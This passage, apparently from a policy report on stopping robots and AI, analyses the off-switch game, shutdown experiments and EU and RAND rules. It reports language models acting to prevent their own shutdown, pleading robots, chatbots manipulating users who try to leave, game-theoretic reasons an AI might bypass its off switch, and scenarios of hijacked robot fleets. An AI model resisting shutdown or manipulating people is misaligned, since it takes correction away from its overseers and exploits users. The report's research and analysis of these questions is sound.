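As with software, a method for breaking into one G1 works on every G1 with the same flaw. Update and cloud services also connect the robots, even when they are far apart. Feng and colleagues place both services in the layer of a robot system that links a whole fleet to shared AI models, and they warn that faults rarely stay in the layer where they begin.

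A fleet of different makes would limit the damage from any one flaw. Norway's transport ministry warns that if a few suppliers dominate, a digital attack on one of them could disable a significant part of the national bus fleet. That risk would exist even if all the suppliers were friendly, but the roads agency estimates that by 2033, without new measures, about 60 per cent of the country's buses will come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation.

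But an infection can take over only robots that somebody has already built. Suppose 20 robots in a warehouse share a flaw like Unitree's and the number infected doubles every minute. All 20 will be infected within five minutes, and the infection will then stop until another vulnerable robot comes within range. If 1,000 such robots are in separate houses, out of radio range of one another, an intruder who infects one may get no further. An intruder who controls the maker's update service could reach all 1,000, but couldn't make more robots the way a program can make copies of itself.

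A hijacked robot also has to be near a person to hit them, but some other attacks don't have this limit. AHA! warns that a compromised robot could spy on its surroundings or be used to attack other computers, which could be anywhere.

Stopped buses can also harm people who are nowhere near them. Ruter's chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, learned from a former adviser to Kyiv's mayor that the city had used its public transport systems to direct people to shelters and coordinate evacuations. If somebody disabled Oslo's buses during an evacuation, people across the city could be left waiting, even if every bus was parked safely in its depot.

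## Whether the off switch gets used: a model and experiments with people

A stop button is useless if the machine disables it or the person nearby decides not to press it. A small mathematical model, the off-switch game, shows when an AI would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Psychologists have studied whether people will use the switch, mostly by asking them to turn off robots that beg to stay on.

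### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that almost any goal gives a robot a reason to stay on because, as he puts it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He disagrees with people who have argued since Turing's talk that an AI would have no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself.

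Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, turn this dispute into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Its aim is to get the best result for the human. It moves first and has three options:

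- It can act at once and bypass the switch. This is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. A human who knows U and never errs blocks every harmful action, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.9 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.1 probability of being worth −20. Let e be the probability that the human chooses wrongly, whether by blocking a good action or allowing a harmful one.

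| Robot's move | Result if the action is good | Result if it is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, and the human never errs | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Waits, and the human errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 9 − 11e |

If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 7, because the human blocks the one case in ten that would have lost 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot always has a reason to wait for such a human if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, which is better than acting only while e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

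That limit depends heavily on how confident the robot is that its action is good. If it puts the probability of harm at 1 per cent instead of 10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch once the human errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. If the robot is certain its action is good, it does worse by waiting whenever the human has any chance of error.

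Sometimes that is the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult the same way.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper models this too. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. In the example above, a human with β = 5 allows the good action 88 per cent of the time and the harmful one 2 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.9, which is more than acting. With β = 10, the figures are 73 and 12 per cent, and waiting is worth 6.3, which is less than acting.

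If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it gets slightly better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot gains most from waiting when it is very unsure about U and the human's decision depends strongly on how good the action is.

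### What the result depends on

For the robot to wait, it must be uncertain about U and also treat the human's choice as evidence about U. If it assumes that the human presses the switch at random, then waiting is worth 7p in the example, where p is the probability that the human allows the action, and 7p is never more than 7.

The human's choice also has to be the robot's only source of new information, a limit that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, learn the true value of U another way, and then act only if U was positive. That would be worth 9, with no loss from human error, so it would be better than waiting for any fallible person.

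Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the more basic problem that programmers may give the robot a wrong model of human values. The paper analyses a sign error, where the robot counts something bad as good. If the robot in the example took −20 for +20, it would expect 11 from acting and 11(1 − e) from waiting, so any human error would give it a reason to bypass the switch. Carey argues that mistakes of this general kind are realistic and that an agent's incentives are no substitute for a working shutdown button. A factory arm's emergency stop is such a button, because it cuts the power without involving the software that steers the arm.

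Other papers relax the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal distribution and the formula for human error typically unrealistic, and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, which seems closer to practice. OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 may have reasoned well and still let the run continue because they didn't know enough.

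In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, programming a robot to be more uncertain than its evidence justified made it more likely to wait but less valuable to its customer. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A company that sells robots therefore has a commercial reason to make them more certain.

Developers don't have to build an AI this way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that for an agent that treats its goal as settled, a human's power to override it is a disadvantage, whatever the goal is, but accepts that the off-switch game is an exception. It also discusses a suggestion by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that training could produce deference directly by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. If that works, an AI might accept shutdown without doing the calculations above, but it might not defer in situations unlike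 those it was trained on.

The model applies to a program in a data centre as much as to a humanoid robot. Although the paper uses the word "robot", its proof depends only on beliefs, payoffs and the order of moves. The paper even suggests that one player could stand for humanity and the other for all AI systems together.

The game assumes, though, that the robot loses nothing by waiting. In the example, if it lost more than 2 by waiting for a perfect human, it would do better to act at once. A loss that large is more likely for a robot in mid-stride than for a program.

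### Language models that avoided shutdown

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten physical trials are too few to tell whether using a real robot made any difference.

Results of this kind may reflect unclear instructions more than any tendency towards self-preservation. Google DeepMind researchers argued this about an earlier, software-only Palisade experiment. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, then tested the argument on one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs under Palisade's original instructions, which already asked it to allow shutdown. It did not resist in any of 100 runs when the instructions, modelled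 on Google DeepMind's, made shutdown the highest priority. The true rate under those instructions could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and other models may behave differently.

Unclear instructions probably explain much of the resistance to shutdown, but perhaps not all of it. In the robot-dog test, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not end it in simulation. Those instructions may still have been somewhat ambiguous. Even so, a robot like the one in the off-switch game would defer when an order was unclear, because the human's attempt to stop it would show what the human wanted. A model that responds to ambiguity by finishing its task does the opposite, which matters because people often give ambiguous orders.

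### A robot cat that begged

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) tested whether people find it harder to switch off a robot that seems clever and friendly. They used the iCat, a 38 cm tabletop robot with a movable face. Each participant spent eight minutes as its partner in Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code. The robot made intelligent suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It either asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

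The participants had read that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot began to beg. They had to turn a dial to shut it down, and the robot's speech slowed as they turned it.

Every participant switched it off. What differed was the average time between the instruction and the dial reaching "off":

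| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unintelligent robot | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Intelligent robot | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Turning the dial took only a second or two of this time. Intelligence and agreeableness both had statistically significant effects, although the effect of intelligence was only just significant (p = 0.048).

The researchers recruited 49 people, mostly from around Eindhoven University of Technology, but had to exclude 11 because of a software error or irregularities in the procedure. That left only 8 to 11 people in each group, and the researchers advise great care with the results. Times also varied widely among the people with the intelligent, agreeable robot, so a few very slow participants could have raised that group's average considerably.

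It also isn't clear why people hesitated. Bartneck and colleagues think it was because the intelligent robot seemed more alive. They consider it less likely that people hesitated because the robot seemed more expensive, but say they can't rule this out without further measurements. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment can't show how much the begging mattered. The robot also had little intelligence of its own. An operator in the next room was controlling it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Good News* points out.

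### "Please do not switch me off"

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, included a group whose robot did not object to being switched off. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all of them students, with an average age of about 23. Each person spent ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. In the "social" version the robot joked and talked about itself, while in the "functional" version it was polite but impersonal.

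Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

| | Left the robot on | Tried to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 of 43 (30%) | 30 of 43 |
| Robot kept quiet | 1 of 42 (2%) | 41 of 42 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The robot's earlier manner had no significant effect on whether people left it on. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. A few gave more ordinary reasons, such as having a free choice or being afraid of doing something wrong.

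People who did switch the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average if it objected and 4.7 if it didn't. They took longest when the functional robot objected, averaging 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 when the social robot did. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that an emotional outburst from such a businesslike machine confused people. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about the same time whether the robot objected or not.

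The paper also reports that people had trouble switching the robot off for reasons unrelated to sympathy. Of the 71 people who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt, and some needed as many as seven. Eleven needed help from the experimenter. All of them had seen the button and heard how it worked before the session. For a machine that somebody may have to stop in a hurry, this is at least as worrying as the 13 people who left the robot on when it objected.

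These participants had permission to switch the robot off but no particular reason to, so leaving it on was not a mistake. If people were equally reluctant when a robot's plan was harmful, they could be harmed even by a robot that left its off switch alone. In the earlier example from the off-switch game, if a human never blocks a good action but allows 30 per cent of harmful ones, waiting is worth 8.4 (9 − 0.3 × 2), still well above the 7 for acting. The robot would therefore have good reason to leave the switch alone, even though 30 per cent of its harmful actions would go ahead. A human who blocks more than two in nine good actions makes waiting worth less than acting, even if they stop every harmful one, which gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch.

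### When the experimenter has said to switch it off

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) reported the closest thing to a replication in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*. Before the session, they told 106 students in Hungary to turn off a Nao robot after guiding it through a task. When each student was about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five students (33 per cent) did not turn it off at that point.

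This is close to the 30 per cent in the German study, even though the students had a direct instruction. But the 35 include people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that switching the robot off was safe and wouldn't harm it. According to the paper's description of the procedure, everybody eventually turned it off. The robot pleaded with every student, so the study doesn't show how many would have held back without a plea.

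Students who had supervised the robot were about as likely to leave it on as those who had worked with it as equals. Supervisors refused the robot's request faster than equals did, but took longer when they gave in. Positive attitudes towards robots made people more likely to give in. Őrsi and colleagues also describe an experiment in Spatola's *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?* (2019), where people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to turn off a protesting robot.

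Firm instructions seem to overcome most of the reluctance. Horstmann and colleagues describe a robot version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which every participant followed orders to give a robot what appeared to be the maximum electric shock, despite feeling uncomfortable. In another study, everyone told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so.

Danger would probably also overcome people's hesitation to switch a robot off. None of the robots in the switching-off experiments was threatening anyone, and the restaurant staff in Cupertino did not hesitate to grab the robot that was scattering their tableware. But where a machine can do harm quickly, even a short hesitation is dangerous. In the German study, the robot's objection added about five seconds to the time people took to switch it off, more than half the time the Cruise car took to hit a pedestrian, drag her and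 stop.

### Whether the body makes the difference

These experiments show that people hesitate to switch off some robots. None of them compared a robot with a chatbot that made the same plea, so they leave open whether people would hesitate less over a program. There are reasons to expect a chatbot to have a similar effect. Horstmann and colleagues start from the theory that people apply social rules to any medium that behaves socially, including ordinary computers. They also cite earlier work which found that a robot's behaviour matters more than its body in making it seem alive.

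The nearest evidence on chatbots is about how they respond when users say goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) describes research on companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. Chatbots from five of the six companies studied used manipulative replies when a user tried to leave. Some replies pleaded with the user, others ignored the farewell, and others described grabbing the user by the arm. All six types of manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than an ordinary goodbye did, although some users felt angry, guilty or uneasy. So a program doesn't need a body to delay people who try to leave. But closing a chat doesn't switch off the model, and users know they can come back.

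A direct test would be fairly easy to run. One group would switch off a robot, and another would shut down a laptop that made the same plea in the same voice. If 30 per cent of people left the robot on and 15 per cent left the laptop on, researchers would need about 120 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be nearly three times the size of the one that heard the robot object in the German study.

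The way a robot's body moves as it shuts down might also affect whether people use the off switch. *It was Tragic* (2025) examines how people interpret the standard shutdown of a robotic arm, in which all the motors cut out at once, and notes that some researchers describe switching a robot off as a "temporary death". A humanoid that collapses when it loses power could look much more like it is dying than an arm does. If that made people reluctant to switch it off, a robot that knelt first would be less upsetting for its owner as well as safer.

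### A switch for emotional modes

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would require humanoid robots to have a separate one-touch switch for their emotional mode, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence. It is aimed at robots that work closely with people, for instance in elderly care and childcare. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December. Unitree, AgiBot and another humanoid maker, UBTech, are helping to draft the standard.

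This switch would leave the robot running, so it is not an emergency stop, but it could make the real off switch easier to use if it also prevented the robot from pleading. In the German study, people hesitated mainly because of the plea, and they took longest to turn off a robot that had been impersonal for ten minutes and then suddenly begged. A robot that dropped the jokes and personal stories but still objected to being turned off would therefore keep the behavior that mattered most. The owner also has to want to use the switch, and someone attached to a robot may be the least likely to turn off its affection.

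## Proposed and existing rules for stopping robots

RAND has suggested a much wider set of rules than China's proposed switch for emotional modes. The rules are meant to keep attackers from taking over large numbers of robots and to help people regain control if attackers succeed. European Union law includes some similar requirements, which take effect between January 2027 and August 2028.

### An attack with other people's robots

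*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer and colleagues) counts self-driving cars, drones, and machines that work in homes and businesses as robots. Millions are already in use, so an attacker who took control of them would not have to build or buy any. A criminal might use someone's home robot to threaten them, while a hostile state or an AI outside human control might direct many machines at once.

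The most detailed example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while driverless cars block the highways and driverless trains block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of the country's container shipping. People then stop trusting robots, but if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained humans to restore the ports.

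Vermeer and colleagues worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, though they accept that experts disagree about when it will arrive. AGI could help an attacker break into many kinds of robot and direct them without a human operator for each. The Unitree flaw and the attack on Hugging Face make parts of this scenario plausible, but a coordinated attack on a port would go far beyond either. Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate how likely such an attack is.

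Vermeer and colleagues think the most dangerous robots would combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. A dexterous arm bolted to a bench can't move around, and a robot vacuum cleaner can't pick up a knife. A robot with legs and hands but a weak computer would need instructions over a communications link, which somebody could cut. A robot with all three could carry out a complicated attack without a link. Vermeer and colleagues warn that such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from hostile control.

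A limit on onboard computing may become less useful because small models keep improving. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that let a model with about 4 billion parameters match larger ones, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by doing more computation for each answer. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model's weights would take up only about 8 gigabytes. The extra computation takes time, though, so it would help a robot's planning more than its reflexes.

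### Limits on AI, speed and force

Vermeer and colleagues give nine example policies, which they say would need careful thought about practical problems and trade-offs. One would ban AGI from the software that controls mobile robots. Narrow AI specialised for navigation and particular tasks would control them instead, though an AGI could help create that narrow AI. Another policy would forbid an AGI from writing or downloading a robot's control software without direct human authorisation and supervision.

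To enforce these bans, a regulator would need a test that separates AGI from narrow AI. Such a test would be difficult to design, because robot makers increasingly want one model that can follow many kinds of instruction. The ban on AGI controllers also wouldn't stop an AGI in a data centre from hacking a robot that ran narrow software and giving it orders.

Limits on speed, range of motion and force are easier to define and check. A 90 kg robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 100 joules of kinetic energy. At half the speed it has about 25 joules, so a collision would do much less damage. But limiting its walking speed would not make a fall less dangerous, and a robot that lifts elderly people out of bed needs to be able to exert a lot of force. The limits also have to be built into the motors or gears, because an attacker who hijacked the robot's software could remove limits set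 only in software.

The paper extends this into a general principle borrowed from cybersecurity, that a robot should have only the features its job requires. A maker would leave out hands, sensors or computing power that the robot didn't need, and would have to justify adding them. This is probably the most dependable of RAND's ideas, because a hacker can't use hardware the robot doesn't have. But it conflicts with the business plans of humanoid makers, which hope to sell their robots as general-purpose workers.

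### Limits on who can reach the robot

The other six policies concern radio signals and updates.

One proposed rule would have robots accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, so that strangers couldn't take them over while they worked. Passengers in a driverless car could still use the internet, as long as their connection had no path to the car's own systems. The robot would need software to decide which sources are authorised, and a flaw in that software could let a stranger take control.

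**Updates by wire.** A robot would receive new software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent an update from going wrong while the robot was carrying something or walking near people, and would make it harder for an intruder to insert software by radio. Vermeer and colleagues also expect it to ensure that robots get regular updates, since every robot has to charge. A harmful update could still be delivered through the wired connection.

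**A secure channel for human control.** Vermeer and colleagues propose letting an authorised person direct a robot away from danger over an encrypted connection, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. They intend this for robots that malfunction, wander towards a hazard or have been hijacked.

**Shutdown receivers.** Robots would have a receiver for a shutdown signal and a set of safe responses. A robot's priorities would be, in order, to avoid people, avoid critical infrastructure, and move to a safe area to wait for repair. A robot in a crowded square could stand still. A drone would have to land or, if it had nowhere to land, crash where it would do little harm, as the Reaper did in 2009.

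**Keep-away signals.** Transmitters at places such as oil refineries would broadcast a signal for robots to stay out, creating a geofence. Lost or faulty robots would still obey it, but an attacker who controlled a robot's software could make the robot ignore it.

**Status beacons** would broadcast each robot's location and condition to people and machines nearby. Participants in RAND's exercises doubted that officials could find out which machines were in use, and beacons could help with this. Drones in the United States already have to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, as Perlo and colleagues note in their review of existing policy. But a hijacked robot might broadcast that everything was normal, so beacons are more reliable for locating robots that haven't been hijacked than for showing which robots are safe.

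### Conflicts between the rules

Anyone who adopted the whole list would close off most radio reception and then require robots to listen for shutdown commands, keep-away signals and human instructions. Vermeer and colleagues allow for this by making an exception for authorised control, but each exception gives an intruder something to attack. The damage would depend on which signal the intruder could imitate:

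| Signal | What somebody who could imitate it might do |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stop robots, perhaps in dangerous places |
| Keep-away | Shut robots out of an area, or herd them by blocking their other routes |
| Human control | Direct robots wherever the channel allows |

A receiver that can only stop a robot is much safer than one that can also move it. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the keep-away receiver might also tell robots where to go to shut down. That would be useful in an emergency, but the signal could then also be used to gather robots in one place.

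The number of people who can send the signal also affects how likely its key is to leak and how quickly a robot can be stopped. Suppose police and fire crews carry 10,000 transmitters that share one secret key, and each transmitter has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the key through theft or carelessness. The chance that the key leaks within a year is then about 63 per cent. If only the maker has the key, a leak is less likely, but a police officer facing a dangerous robot has to telephone the maker. Giving each transmitter its own key would let officials cancel a stolen one, but they would have to tell every robot about the cancellation. If robots could receive the cancellation only by wire, a thief could keep using the stolen key on each robot until it was next plugged in to charge.

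Allowing robots to receive updates only by wire at a charging station would slow both urgent repairs and attacks, just as connecting buses infrequently would. If robots charge every eight hours, a fix reaches each one after four hours on average, which is a reasonable delay in exchange for some time to catch a harmful update. The rule works less well once an attacker has control, because a hijacked robot can stay away from the charging station until its battery runs out.

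A shutdown receiver also has to work on a robot whose software has turned hostile. The receiver could bypass the main computer and cut power to the motors, like the emergency stop circuit on a factory arm. But then it couldn't steer the robot away from people or find it a safe place to stop, because those tasks need cameras, maps and balance software. A compromise would be to give the robot a few seconds to stop safely and then cut the power whatever the software does. A drone would need longer, and a hijacker could use whatever time the designers allowed.

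If robots ignored every unauthorised signal, outsiders would also lose a way to stop them. A bystander without a transmitter would still need a button on the robot, and none of RAND's nine examples requires one.

### RAND's doubts about enforcement

Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings, and that few if any combinations of abilities could be restricted everywhere without harming the economy. A robot that can walk, handle objects and think for itself is valuable and dangerous for the same reasons. They would therefore make most restrictions depend on the setting. For example, they would let people use a cleaning robot freely at home, might require extra rules for it on a military base, and would ban it from the Oval Office.

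They support a complete ban mainly for extreme cases, such as sales to civilians of armed, generally capable robots that run AGI. Even then, people would first have to agree that the ban was necessary. Honest makers might follow its exact wording but still defeat its purpose, and malicious ones could ignore it. Inspections could also be hard to scale up to the number of robots.

Inspectors could save work by testing a few robots of each model, since the rest have the same hardware. These tests would be enough to check how strong a motor is or whether a robot has a shutdown receiver. They would provide weaker evidence about software, which the maker can change after the inspection. A state that built robots for an attack, or secretly altered the ones it exported, would not submit an honest sample.

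Vermeer and colleagues want the United States to begin building institutions for this work while designs are still easy to change. They cite aviation regulators as an imperfect model. Those regulators have an easier job in one respect, because airliners are few, expensive and easy to count.

### Emergency stops and supervisors in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, covers many of the same problems and will bind manufacturers. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* by the certification company Intertek.

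Most machines must have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. It must work in every operating mode and stop the danger as fast as possible "without creating additional risks". After somebody presses it, the machine must stay stopped until the emergency stop is released, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A maker can leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't make the machine stop sooner.

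If a humanoid falls over when it loses power, cutting the power to stop it quickly can create a new risk. The Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger "safeguard movements", which could include kneeling. It also requires that losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard, which may be difficult for a two-legged robot to meet if its battery dies while someone is standing beside it.

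The rules for autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse vehicles, require more than an emergency stop. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. This remote control is narrower than the control channel RAND suggests, so a thief who got into it could do less. The machine must keep carrying out its own safety functions even when a supervisor gives an order. It must also work inside a protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both.

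The machine must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. Cutting the network should therefore stop it even if its AI model runs on board, unlike a robot designed to carry on without a connection. This gives people a simple and dependable way to contain the machine, but an attacker with a jammer could stop it the same way. A single network fault could also halt every machine in a warehouse, just as a lost connection may have halted Baidu's cars in Wuhan.

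The rule requires that the supervisor's controls work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras. That makes sense for starting or moving the machine. Taken literally, though, it would also block a remote stop when the cameras fail, which may be just when the supervisor wants one. Stopping the machine would then depend on its own protective devices or on somebody nearby.

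Several of these requirements resemble RAND's proposals:

| Vermeer and colleagues' proposal | Closest requirement in the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Accept radio signals only from authorised sources | Remote-controlled machines must respond only to the intended control units |
| Update software only by wire | Makers must protect safety-critical software against tampering, and the machine must keep evidence of changes |
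| Shut down on a wireless signal | Remote-controlled machines must stop on a stop signal, when a safety fault appears, or when an expected control signal doesn't arrive in time |
| Limit what the robot can do | Machines whose behaviour evolves must stay within their defined task and movement space |

The rule that a remotely driven machine must stop when it loses its control signal is particularly useful, because it works even if an outsider has blocked the stop command. In Ukraine, by contrast, a drone with onboard guidance completes its attack when the signal disappears.

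The European Union's Regulation excludes most of the machines in the earlier cases. It does not cover weapons, aircraft used for transport, machines designed specially for the military or police, or road vehicles that fall under separate vehicle law, so the Reaper, the drones in Ukraine, robotaxis and Yutong's buses would all be outside it. It also excludes many household appliances because other product laws cover them, and it isn't obvious whether that exclusion would apply to a humanoid that does the laundry. The Regulation more clearly covers humanoids in warehouses and factories.

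### The stop button in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, whether or not those systems have a physical body, to let human overseers intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

In July 2026, lawmakers postponed this duty and changed how it will apply to robots. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also stops the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

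| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Emergency stops and supervision under the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Article 14 for high-risk uses of AI, such as identifying people remotely by their faces | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 for AI in other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The change spares companies from proving the safety of the same robot under two laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the high-risk requirements still have to be added to the rules for machines. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026).

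Critics doubt that workers will be as well protected under separate machinery rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* points out that the AI Act has binding requirements designed specifically for AI, and that workers can die if the AI responsible for their safety fails. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* also criticises the move. On the planned timetable, robots get AI-specific rules no later than other products. The critics' concern will look much stronger if the Commission misses the date, because the machinery rules will then lack those requirements and manufacturers won't have to follow the AI Act's version directly either, although robots would still need emergency stops.

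The European Union's definition of high risk could also leave out some robots, because AI that a company uses only for convenience, efficiency or automation does not count as a safety component. But a component whose failure endangers people does count, so a maker would struggle to argue that the model moving a 90 kg humanoid falls outside the definition.

### Whether software-only AI needs a stop button by law

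Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the nearest equivalent in EU law to an emergency stop for software-only AI. The Act is in force, but Article 14 does not apply until 2 December 2027, when it will cover software with listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification or sorting job applications. It would usually not cover a general coding agent.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Makers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A program that a bank bought in 2026 might therefore never need an Article 14 stop function if its design never changes significantly.

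The AI Act generally exempts testing before a product's release, so it probably would not have required a stop button for OpenAI's agents in July 2026, even if Article 14 had already applied. Yet the agents reached another company's servers during a test. A stop button would have been of limited help anyway, since OpenAI could already end the runs but took weeks to decide to.

A factory arm's emergency stop halts the whole machine, but a stop control for an AI program may halt only one copy. A company could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act by letting each customer halt the system that customer uses, while the same model kept running for everyone else. Article 14 also works only if the people in charge still control the computers. To stop copies on other people's computers, a law would need something like the licensed chips proposed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which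 would not cover chips already sold.

### Gaps in American, European and British policy

Perlo and colleagues reviewed policy in the United States, the EU and Britain in 2025 and found that rules for embodied AI mostly concern cars and drones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company legally responsible for a car while it drives itself, and British drones must be able to land safely if they lose contact. Regulators can write such rules fairly easily because cars mostly stay on roads, but a robot that can enter a house, a shop or a school has no comparable boundary.

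Perlo and colleagues identify the lack of suitable certification as a major gap. Laboratories that check materials and locking mechanisms are ill-equipped to assess a robot that reasons and learns, and it is unclear which regulator should do this. There are also few reliable tests of how such robots behave, including whether they stay within the setting their makers intended. In the United States, a proposed federal programme called AV STEP would require makers of approved self-driving cars to share information about training, operating conditions and oversight. Perlo and colleagues think the programme could be extended to other robots, but nobody has settled who would run it.

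Of Perlo and colleagues' criticisms, the one about monitoring is the most relevant to stopping a robot. The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine with evolving behaviour "at all times". Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting the robot's actions as it moves, sending it a new model over the air, or something else, and whether the user, the government or a private body should do it. The answer would affect RAND's proposal for wired updates, because a robot that can receive updates only at its charging station can't receive every kind of correction at all times.

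They also call the record-keeping rules contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires one year and the AI Act at least six months. "Contradictory" is too strong, since a maker that keeps its records for a year meets both. Their complaint that the two laws overlap confusingly was fairer when they made it, but the 2026 changes should remove much of the overlap.

The law also may not make clear whether the owner, the software developer or the manufacturer is liable if an autonomous robot injures somebody. Perlo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers might be liable if they fail to offer a safety update. Such a rule would give manufacturers a financial reason to keep a connection to every robot they sell, the kind of connection that worried Ruter.

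Perlo and colleagues, who call for regulation, dispute the objection that making language models safe would also make robots safe. They argue that a robot can fail in ways a language model can't, for instance because its hardware and software don't match or because the real world differs from its training simulation. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reach a similar view from research on AI models. They expect a model's risks to change when somebody gives it a body, so they think testing the model alone would not be enough and the companies along the supply chain would have to coordinate.

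Another objection is that short battery life, weak onboard computers and limited movement already restrain robots. For now, a hijacked warehouse robot that stays away from its charger will stop when its battery runs out, whatever the law requires. Perlo and colleagues accept that these limits give designers time, but expect research to remove them. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a later version for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, still calls for mandatory testing and certification before the limits disappear.
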